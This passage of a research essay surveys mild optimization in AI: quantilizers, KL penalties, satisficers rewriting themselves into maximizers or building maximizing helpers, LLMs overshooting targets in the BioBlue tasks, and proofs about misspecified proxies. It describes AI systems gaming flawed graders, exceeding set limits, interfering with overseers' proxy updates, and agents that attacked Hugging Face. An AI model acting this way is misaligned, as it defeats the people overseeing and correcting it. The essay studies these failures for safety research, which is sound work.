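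According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later extended the theory to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent. She found an algorithm that computes the right policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization. The independence assumption excludes schemes whose harm depends on completing every step.

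### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach the finish quickly but was scored on how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and Carey counted time spent doing this as a hidden loss.

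The quantilizers learned to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest scores. For comparison, Carey trained an imitator on all the demonstrations and an optimizer on the flawed score alone.

The optimizers gamed the score in every task, and the quantilizers' true performance was better than theirs. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the plain imitator at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. Carey's abstract is therefore too favourable in reporting that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

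Only the pinball task met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, but the method worked best at hopping. Carey points out that the agents only approximated a quantilizer, because they learned from samples of the base distribution. Keeping only the top demonstrations also left less data, which may have affected the results. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of hopping but only 380 of pinball, so the top 1% of pinball games was about four.

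### KL penalties

The common practical relative of quantilization is a penalty for moving away from a base model. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from its reward. They then train the policy π to maximize

E_π[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R is the reward, π₀ is the base model (usually the model as it was before this stage of training) and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this quantity:

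π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β).

An answer the base never gives stays impossible. Every other answer becomes more or less likely depending on the size of its reward.

Suppose the base exploits the grader one time in 10,000, and an exploit earns a reward of 2 while any other answer earns 1. With β = 0.5, the trained policy exploits the grader 0.07 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 69 percent of the time. If the grader made a worse mistake and gave the exploit 11 instead of 2, the policy with β = 0.5 would use it almost every time. A quantilizer would behave the same whether the exploit earned 2 or 11, because its behavior depends only on how the rewards rank the answers.

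Developers can also set a target or a limit for the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base. If the base takes an action once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer can take it at most 1 percent of the time. A policy limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could take that action 57 percent of the time. If scores are normally distributed, such a policy can raise the average score by at most about 3.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

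Limiting the KL divergence constrains a policy even less when ratings are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model gives an answer rated t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives an answer rated 1,000 one time in 100 raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that gives an answer rated a million one time in 100,000 gets the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its answers are like the base model's, so people get almost no benefit from the extra reward. With normally distributed ratings, the same gain requires more divergence as t rises, so a penalty on divergence discourages it.

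Kwa and colleagues show only that such policies exist, and they think training would more likely produce a different policy. They also searched for texts that a real reward model would rate extremely highly. Using the highest-rated one in 1 percent of answers would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is consistent with their finding that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

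Limiting the reward for each answer would remove the heavy tail, but the loss in performance depends on the task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers limit its reward, it has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

A KL penalty may not be enough even when the reward model's errors have light tails, because the errors may still depend on what the answer is like. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training with flawed reward models has worked as well as it has. They also cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that penalizing differences in action probabilities can be ineffective. A driver who turns the wheel sharply once in an hour takes almost the same actions as one who doesn't, but the car may end up somewhere very different. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore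 proposed penalizing differences in the situations a policy reaches.

### Staying close to an imitator

Even if a policy stays close to its base model, the base model may be a poor copy of the people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how much that matters.

Two policies can each be close to a third without being close to each other when closeness is measured by KL divergence, because it is not an ordinary distance. For example, suppose a person never deletes a client's files. Limited data can't rule out deletion, so an imitator trained on it might give deletion a probability of 0.5 percent. By the usual measure of an imitator's accuracy, this is an error of only 0.005 nats. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes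 deletes files and the person never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result about an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives hypotheses with shorter programs a higher prior probability. One hypothesis is that the person always behaves as usual. Another is that the person behaves as usual until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all the data until the event occurs.

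If the second program is 30 bits longer, its prior probability is about a billionth of the first one's. A policy trained for reward can wait for the event and then follow the second program. This adds at most 30 bits of divergence in total, or about 21 nats, however long the policy continues. Reward-maximizing behaviour may be very unlike a person's, but it can have a short description, so an imitator is slow to rule it out in new situations.

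More data about the person helps very little. It makes simple events that have never occurred harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extraordinarily slowly.

A critic of quantilizers had made the related argument that a quantilizer is much like a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies that can be described in at most log₂(1/q) bits, or about 10 bits for q = 0.001. This is true if the base produces programs from random bits, but if the base imitates people, the restriction depends on how unlikely a person would be to produce the plan. The result about imitators weakens this defence, because a learned imitator may assign too much probability to simple, inhuman plans.

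Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. They trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by a copy of Mixtral. After each of the student's replies, another model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Over a whole conversation, the policy could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

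The policy learned to have the teacher say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the reward was a neutral 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Further silence added little, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to a silent teacher staying silent. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared the conversations and chose the original Mixtral's over the 20-nat policy's 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat policy's 85 percent of the time.

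A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to an unhappy student with silence. The policy was therefore probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the divergence per word was lower. Developers who track only the divergence per word could miss a change like this.

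The experiment supports part of the theory. Silence was simple and probably earned the highest reward, but the reward was not what made it simple, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour tends to be simple. The harm was also minor.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. If the person would never delete the files under one of those hypotheses, the imitator gives deletion a probability of zero. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of the person.

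The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Its requests become rarer over time, but Cohen and colleagues concede that needing people on hand could be a serious drawback. They could not test the imitator because nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of it. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI can surpass people.

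Some later work applies caution to the grader instead, including the selection rules in Huang and colleagues' work and *From Curiosity to Caution*. These rules don't give Taylor's kind of protection against harms nobody has thought of.

### Aspirations and multiple thresholds

A satisficer's target sets a minimum but no maximum. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents that try to meet a target without exceeding it. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists their informal introduction and basic algorithm, both from April 2024. In these aspiration-based designs, the agent might have to make its expected number of paperclips equal to 100, or keep it within a range around 100. It doesn't maximize anything, and it can use any remaining freedom to satisfy further safety criteria.

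The further criteria are essential. Suppose that an agent with a target of 100 paperclips has three plans, which produce 40, 120 and a million paperclips. If it chooses the 120-paperclip plan three times in four and the 40-paperclip plan otherwise, it averages exactly 100. It gets the same average if it chooses the million-paperclip plan about six times in 100,000 and the 40-paperclip plan otherwise. Both strategies meet the target, but a preference for predictable results would exclude the second strategy.

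This approach gives up any benefit from a higher total, so it suits tasks where people can say in advance how much they want. A flawed measure can still cause trouble, because if the agent can make a counter read 100 without making any paperclips, doing so meets the target exactly.

Developers can also set thresholds for some qualities of an answer and maximize another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method of this kind that steers a language model while it writes, without changing its parameters. For example, it could look for the most helpful answer among those whose harmlessness score is high enough. The helpfulness score can't be higher than it would be without the threshold. The paper tests the method with three sets of preferences and proves bounds on how far its results fall short of the best possible ones.

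SITAlign still maximizes its main score, so it can still select for errors in that score. It may also select for errors in the other scores. If harmful answers tend to be the most helpful, the search will favour those that the harmlessness grader wrongly passed. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves for future research whether satisficing reduces overoptimization of reward models, so its experiments are not evidence that satisficing does so.

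### Softer optimization and errors in the goal

All these methods assume a flawed grader or score. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, applied softer optimization to an agent whose own goal is slightly wrong. He argued that if the agent optimizes less strongly, more goals are good enough, so designers can more easily give it an acceptable one.

Suppose that an agent's goal leads it to overrate some disastrous plans, and that a trusted base would choose one of these plans with probability p. If the agent quantilizes, it picks at random from the top fraction q of the base's plans, as ranked by its goal. Taylor's bound limits its chance of choosing one of the overrated plans to p/q, which is 1/q times the base's chance. To keep this below 1 percent, p has to be below one in 10,000 if q is 0.01, and below one in 100 million if q is 0.000001. An agent that searches the whole base for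 the highest score can fail because of a single overrated plan.

Turner and Shah disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong value would do. Softer optimization gives Turner's side a reason to expect some errors to be harmless, even in an agent that plans. This reason doesn't depend on the claim that such an agent has no interest in fooling a grader.

But soft optimization helps mainly with errors that concern rare plans. If an agent has come to value pictures of diamonds, as in Shah's example, it will still choose from the plans that make the most pictures when it quantilizes. A base distribution of human plans should keep it from filling the universe with pictures, since people seldom try to do that, but its owners still won't get diamonds.

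An operator can quantilize a model's outputs from outside, regardless of the model's goals, but a limit on the agent's own planning has to be part of how the agent makes decisions. An agent that values quartz would expect to get more of it by searching harder, so training would have to instil a lasting restraint on search as well as the value itself.

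## Whether a satisficer turns itself into a maximizer

Mild optimization protects people only as long as the agent stays mild. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to rewrite its own program can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. If he is right, a specification failure argument that needs a maximizer doesn't have to assume one at the start, because a milder agent could become one.

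Armstrong's satisficer gets one unit of utility per paperclip and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90 percent sure of having made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. His argument rests on the inequality

E[U | an agent that maximizes U exists] ≥ E[U | an agent that satisfices U exists].

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected U. A satisficer with the same knowledge and abilities sometimes takes another option, so on average it gets the same U or less. If the satisficer needs a complicated strategy to reach its target, it could work through the strategy itself or turn itself into a maximizer, which would do at least as well. For a program that can edit itself, the edit may be much simpler than the strategy. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless designers find very good criteria for ruling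 out this change.

He allowed an exception when other agents penalize an agent for being a maximizer. This exception applies only if they react to what kind of agent it is, and not just to what it does. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might also prefer modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could end in defeat, but a competent maximizer would take that opposition into account too.

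### The game show

The best example came from a reader, BruceyB. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

Sally knows before the toss that she will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Her expected utility if she remains a satisficer is therefore

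½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5,

which is below the target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expected utility would be

½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9.

Rewriting herself as a maximizer meets the target and staying as she is does not, so she rewrites herself.

The example depends on Sally's target of 9, which is the highest average that any strategy can achieve in this game. To meet it, she has to do as well as a maximizer would. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. The example would still work if she chose between the 9 and the 10 at random instead of always taking the first acceptable prize, because she would average 8.75, which is still below 9.

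A firm commitment to refuse the first prize would also be enough, without a new personality, and she could go on satisficing in the rest of her life. BruceyB and others noticed that an agent that chooses a whole strategy in advance and sticks to it doesn't have to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. A commenter pointed out that it would still be closer to the original satisficer, because when several strategies clear the threshold, it can choose among them by its old tie-breaking rule.

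### Permission and preference

Let t be the target, S the utility the agent expects if it remains a satisficer, and M the utility it expects if it becomes a maximizer. Armstrong's inequality is M ≥ S. If S is below t but M reaches it, as on the game show, only becoming a maximizer is acceptable. If both are below t, neither choice is acceptable. If S reaches t, both choices are acceptable, and the satisficer's rule does not favour the change. The title of Armstrong's essay says that satisficers "want" to become maximizers, but the inequality shows only that they are allowed to.

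A reader raised this objection, asking Armstrong why a satisficer that expected to do well enough would not be satisfied to remain one. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer is enough by itself to meet the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not be. If staying were always good enough, he said, the agent would remain a satisficer forever and never get anything done. This is a fair point about an agent with no plan, but an agent that expects to carry out an ordinary plan and make its ten paperclips reaches its target by staying a satisficer.

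Even if a satisficer is only permitted to become a maximizer, it may eventually do so if it makes enough decisions. Suppose it picks at random from the acceptable actions, and at each decision one in 1,000 of these would turn it into a maximizer. The chance that it has changed is 63 percent after 1,000 decisions and more than 99 percent after 5,000. The change is hard to undo, because a maximizer would not usually gain by becoming a satisficer again. As with dangerous plans, the risk depends on the order in which the agent searches its options.

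The wiki article *Mild optimization* describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of its present way of thinking, but it also approves of others, including maximizing. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong denied that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, since they sometimes prefer to change. The wiki article considers a satisficer whose present methods are good enough, whereas Sally, the satisficer in Armstrong's example, has methods that fall short.

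### Where the cap goes

Whether the argument works also depends on what the agent caps. One of Armstrong's commenters compared two formulas for an agent that makes X paperclips and has a target of 9:

min(E[X], 9) and E[min(X, 9)].

The first caps the expected number of paperclips. The second caps the value of each outcome and then takes the average, so paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing.

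The two formulas differ on a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise produces none. It produces 10 paperclips in expectation, so the first formula gives it the full score of 9, the same as a certain 9 paperclips. The second gives it 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. An agent that caps expected utility would therefore accept a gamble that almost certainly produces nothing, while an agent that caps utility would refuse it.

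A paperclip maximizer would take the gamble too, because an expected 10 paperclips is more than 9. An agent that caps its utility at 9 therefore has a strong reason not to become a maximizer, since the change could reduce its expected capped utility from 9 to almost nothing. Armstrong's inequality doesn't apply to this agent, because the inequality compares expected values of X and the agent cares about min(X, 9).

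Armstrong had distinguished the two kinds of agent at the start of his essay, and he called the second kind simply a maximizer with a bounded utility function. A critic insisted that being satisfied belongs inside the utility function and that the essay was unfair to satisficers. After several exchanges they agreed that the first kind tends to become a maximizer and the second already is one, and Armstrong thought their only remaining disagreement was about terminology.

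A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it appears to have made them, it always gains by becoming more certain that there are ten. *Mild optimization* makes the same point about an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always raises the chance a little, the AI will use all the energy it can get.

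The conclusion depends on the agent's utility function having no penalty for effort. Suppose that each check of the paperclips halves the remaining chance of a mistake, which starts at 10 percent, and that success has a utility of 1. The first check adds 0.05 to expected utility, the sixth about 0.0016 and the seventh about 0.0008. Without a penalty, the agent never stops checking. If its utility function subtracts 0.001 for each check, it stops after six. The designers then have to set a penalty for everything the agent might use up or damage, and they can get those penalties wrong as easily as any other part of the specification.

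### Agents that aim for a range

In 2017 Armstrong described agents that want their expected utility to be neither too low nor too high. *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains that an upper limit can rule out the maximizer's choice and still allow others, whereas a satisficer's threshold can rule out that choice only by ruling out every other choice too.

In his example, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, with equal probability, and the agent chooses between the other two. The table shows what the agent would choose from each pair under several policies.

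| Policy | From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the higher | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |
| Always the lower | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| One circular policy | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The other circular policy | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Take 5, or toss a coin if it is gone | 5 | 5 | 0 or 10 | 5 |

Of the eight policies that don't involve chance, only the two circular ones have an average within the range. One of them picks 5 over 0, 10 over 5 and 0 over 10. An expected-utility maximizer would choose this way only if it were indifferent among all three actions, and then the policies that average 8.33 and 1.67, which are outside the range, would suit it just as well. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't match that of an agent maximizing any utility function over the three actions.

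This is a counterexample to the idea that every non-maximizer turns into a maximizer, but the agent isn't always stable. With the values 0, 5 and 10, it can wait to see which action disappears and then follow the last policy in the table. If the values are 0, 4 and 11, and the 11 disappears, no choice brings its expected utility above 4. So it would want to rewrite itself beforehand to follow a circular policy, which still averages 5. Armstrong told a commenter that this design is highly unstable and will usually turn itself into something else very quickly.

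An agent that aims to keep its utility within a range might turn into a maximizer, though not of its original utility function. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* notes that, without uncertainty, the agent could adopt and maximize a new function that equals 1 when the old utility is within the range and 0 otherwise.

Such an agent can also have reasons to stay ignorant. Armstrong imagines one that wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. If it has a videotape that would settle whether the claim is true, its best move is not to watch the tape.

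Armstrong concedes that the upper limit, which was supposed to rule out extreme plans, still allows a random mixture of an extreme plan and a useless one. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the agent wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 0.9, and an extreme plan is nearly certain to achieve 1. The agent can carry out the extreme plan with probability 0.85 and otherwise do nothing. Discussing this failure in the comments, Armstrong said the design wasn't really any better than a satisficer.

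The agent can choose the extreme plan this often because that plan overshoots the range only slightly, unlike the million-paperclip plan in the earlier example, where the agent had an exact target. One of Armstrong's readers proposed also limiting the variance, which would exclude many such mixtures.

### Building a maximizer

A satisficer that can't edit its own program might still build another agent. One of Armstrong's commenters considered this the real problem and had discussed it in a 2009 essay. A simple way to reach a target is often to build a maximizing helper that gathers resources, and the helper may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needs. Another commenter observed that the helper could be dangerous without being a maximizer, for example if it made paperclips and copies of itself.

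*Can we just make it lazy?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an AI to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hand it all the work. It adds that the AI would not object to curing its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

A satisficer that also minimizes effort can prefer to build a maximizer, not just be willing to. Suppose an AI can do a task itself for 100 units of effort, build a helper that stops when the result is good enough for 30, or build a maximizing helper for 20. A plain satisficer could choose any of the three, but one that also minimizes effort will build the maximizer.

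An AI in this position faces the same difficulty as its own designers, since the helper might pursue something else. That is a reason for caution, but a threshold weakens it. If the AI would succeed 99 percent of the time by doing the task itself and 96 percent of the time by using the helper, a maximizer would do the task itself, while a satisficer with a threshold of 95 percent would accept either option. In this case the satisficer is more willing than the maximizer to release a powerful agent that it doesn't fully control.

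Forbidding the AI to build maximizers is harder than it sounds. The rule has to say which devices count as optimizers, and *Mild optimization* notes that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular state. At many steps in the AI's own reasoning, taking the highest-ranked candidate is also just as easy as taking a random good one, so the AI can do some maximizing without ever deciding to become a maximizer. The article considers a quantilizer some progress, because a quantilizer does not treat rewriting itself as a maximizer, or building one, as just as acceptable as its other options.

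Developers might try to make an AI lastingly lazy by penalizing it for working too hard on practice problems. The longer page *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that this would be only a superficial fix, which would fail as the AI became capable of something like curing cancer and began to modify itself. This is mainly because, according to the page, planning that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler structure than planning that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. That is a judgment about which kinds of planning training tends to find, and the page cites no experiment that tests it. The page also predicts that companies won't try to train lazy AIs, because tenacious agents are more profitable.

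All these versions of the argument assume an agent that compares its possible successors by the utility they would produce, which is a lot to assume about a trained policy. The robot that bins cans has no target and no way to consider a successor, so neither the 2011 argument nor the version with a helper applies to it.

### Language models that overshoot their targets

A trained system might still drift from limited goals to unlimited ones without redesigning anything. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) looked for such drift in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. They gave the models simple tasks that lasted 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep a randomly fluctuating quantity near a target of 100 by deciding how much to consume at each step. Both models mostly succeeded.

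They did much worse with two such quantities. In one run, GPT-4o-mini behaved correctly for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second quantity until it was 227 above its target. In another run, its consumption rose from 15 to 325 units at a time in steps of five, with a few interruptions, by which point the quantity was nearly 11,000 too high. The model kept correcting the first quantity whenever that fell too low, so it had not become generally incoherent.

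In another task, the models divided a limited amount of consumption between two resources with diminishing returns, so a balanced split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 5 and 5, then 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, and by the eleventh step 10 and 0. It stayed there for the rest of the run and finished with 1,076 of one resource and 154 of the other. A hint about balancing helped considerably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o-mini still went from an even split to 0 and 10 within six steps.

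Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimization, but the models were not maximizing reward. According to an earlier write-up by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, the experimenters told the model its reward at every step, and the reward fell when a quantity rose too far above its target. A model maximizing reward would have kept both quantities near 100. The runaway behaviour scored badly, so it was not specification gaming either.

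The regular steps in the models' choices, such as consumption that goes 15, 20, 25, 30 or a division that shifts by one unit each time, suggest a simpler explanation: the models were continuing number sequences they had written themselves. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o-mini kept repeating the amounts 2, 3, 4 while the stock was at its maximum. It was harvesting too little, which fits repetition much better than a drive to maximize.

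The experimenters list this among several hypotheses. Another is that training adds up the rewards for different goals, so that rewards of 10 and 0 are worth as much as 5 and 5. Training this way would have done little to teach a model to balance its goals. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours repetition as the explanation, but it leaves open why the runaway behaviour appeared only in tasks with more than one objective.

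It is also unclear how common the failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published excerpts to illustrate the failures and reported no overall rates. According to the earlier write-up, some runs succeeded to the end, and models that went wrong usually did not recover. The follow-up plan *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint* says that models "occasionally flip" into this behaviour. Results from two small 2024 models also give little indication of what the much more capable agents of 2026 would do.

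Armstrong's satisficer turns itself into a maximizer because doing so serves its target. The models in these experiments departed from the targets in their instructions. Their parameters were fixed, and they had no opportunity to redesign themselves. The experiments therefore don't support the 2011 argument, but they do show that a model may exceed a limit written into its task, even when the task's reward includes that limit too.

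### Open-ended goals from training

In February 2026, Jemal Young asked *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* He suggested that developers might train models on tasks with no natural end, or use a reward that keeps accumulating, with no final reward and no penalty for time, as in the boat-racing game. He also considered whether training on a limited task could produce a policy with an unlimited goal of its own, but thought this very unlikely because the goal would have to last beyond the training episode, do better than simpler habits, and persist despite any penalty for wasted computation.

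Young rejected the idea that an AI would go on working just to become more certain of success. He thinks current models are satisficers that don't seem to reason about minimizing uncertainty. He replied to a critic that models are trained to be helpful now, "and they stop just fine".

The agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later complicate this, because they kept going for days although they already had answers that would have passed. They may have been seeking greater certainty, or they may have been satisficers that thought they were failing. A satisficer below its threshold has reason to make the same choices as a maximizer, so we can't tell from an agent's persistence which kind it is unless we know how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

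The critic who disputed Young's claim argued that models stop mainly because they lose track of long contexts and learn poorly within them. On this view, a more capable future model with the same values as current models would maximize. Better memory alone should then make models keep working after a task is plainly finished, which developers could check as context handling improves.

Another reply held that people will ask for open-ended action, for instance by telling a capable AI to make things really great for humanity, so no accident of training is needed. The same commenter thought that a capable mind is very likely to care about the world broadly even without such a request. The commenter's example was that people who discovered they lived in a computer simulation would want to stop anyone outside from switching the computer off, although neither evolution nor experience had trained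 them to act outside the simulation. The commenter admitted to having no good written argument for the general claim. The example also involves only human minds, and Young and his critics disagree about whether a trained model's values would extend to new situations in the same way.

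## What the formal results on expected-utility maximizers prove about other agents

Most theorems about specification failure concern an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility or reward. Whether a theorem also applies to other agents depends on how its proof uses maximization, since some proofs require the exact maximum and others require only a process that keeps raising a score.

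### Variables missing from the objective

A linear programme, in which the objective and the limits are all linear, shows most simply how the variables in Russell's argument end up at extreme values. Suppose a machine has 10 kilowatts of power. Each kilowatt makes one box of paperclips an hour, and heating the building takes up to 1 kilowatt from the same supply. If x is the power used for paperclips and h is the power used for heating, the machine's problem is to

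maximize x, subject to x + h ≤ 10, x ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 1.

The solution is x = 10 and h = 0, so the heating goes off completely, even though full heating would mean only one fewer box in every ten.

A machine that only has to make at least 9 boxes an hour can leave the heating fully on, but it could also turn the heating off. If it picks at random from the plans that make at least 9 boxes, the heating runs at a third of full power on average. With a threshold of 9.9 boxes, the average falls to about 3 percent. The extreme result is therefore not inevitable when the threshold is below the maximum, but it becomes hard to avoid as the threshold approaches the maximum.

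Exact maximization doesn't always push the omitted variable to an extreme either. If the heating ran on gas, its setting would not affect the number of boxes, and a maximizer would have no reason to change it. The argument holds only if the omitted variable competes with the objective for something.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds this competition into a general model. A person's utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A constraint limits the possible combinations, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot changes the world to raise a proxy objective that counts some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one a little further and use the room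 this leaves under the constraint to raise an attribute the proxy counts.

That final state may still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

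Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this happens regardless of the robot's algorithm, so the robot need not plan or want anything. But they assume what they call complete optimization, meaning that the proxy eventually gets as close as possible to its highest value, or grows without limit if it has none. A trained policy that raises the proxy for a while and then settles into a routine violates this assumption.

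Their example of a content recommender shows how much the assumption matters. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the results are as follows.

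| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility doesn't fall below its starting value until the proxy score passes 14, which is 99 percent of the maximum. A system that stopped before then would leave people better off than at the start. The final loss is also small here because nothing can fall below zero, whereas the theorem's very bad outcomes require a much lower minimum.

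Stopping early isn't always safe, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, against the worst possible robot, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. They get a better result for an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its gains in the proxy require. For such a robot, small increases in the proxy also raise true utility if the proxy counts the attributes that currently matter most to people relative to the resources they use.

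People can keep this up by updating the proxy as the world changes, as long as the robot works slowly enough for them to react and does not interfere with the updates. An agent whose target is the current proxy has a reason to interfere, while a policy that just responds to whatever instructions it receives does not.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A reward function can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies functions that reward steps toward a goal as if they were part of the goal.

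Their example has three states. An agent starts in a waiting state worth 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state worth −1. From there, it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount. After reaching the goal, it returns to the waiting state.

Suppose an attempt to leave succeeds one time in 100 and the goal is worth 100. The intended policy, which always moves on, takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy reward gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state. Under the proxy, the intended policy averages about 1.03 per step, while a policy that stays in the intermediate state forever averages 5. The true reward for staying there is −1 per step, the worst possible.

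Marklund and colleagues prove a more general statement about this three-state world. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, which measures how much better or worse than average the rewards from that state onward will be. The proxy mixes the two:

proxy = (1 − β)r + βV.

For any fixed β above zero, the policy that maximizes the proxy averages −1 if the goal is valuable enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave. The paper describes this as slight confusion causing severe misalignment. But a smaller β leads to this result only in a more extreme environment. With the numbers above, a maximizer gets trapped in the intermediate state when β is 5 percent but not when it is 1 percent.

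Errors like this can come from learning a reward function from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health. A common learning method assumes that choices reflect only the rewards within the options compared, so it would infer that the person enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by what they expect to follow, then with unlimited suitable data the method learns V instead of r, apart from a constant.

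The theorem about misalignment assumes a policy that maximizes the proxy exactly, but in this example a slightly weaker optimizer does almost as badly. A policy that gets 90 percent of the maximum proxy reward has to spend at least 709 steps in the intermediate state for each visit to the goal, and its true reward averages about −0.75 or less. Stopping just short of the maximum was enough to prevent a loss in the recommendation example, but it isn't enough here because the intended policy earns only about a fifth of the maximum proxy reward. A satisficer with a threshold of 1 could follow either the intended policy or the one that maximizes the proxy.

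Gradual training can reach the bad policy too, because every increase in the average time spent in the intermediate state raises the proxy reward.

Trained agents have behaved in a similar way. Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an agent was trained on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed a ladder, which is a step toward finishing the level, but the agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In a 1998 study, an agent steering a bicycle got rewards for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle the destination without arriving.

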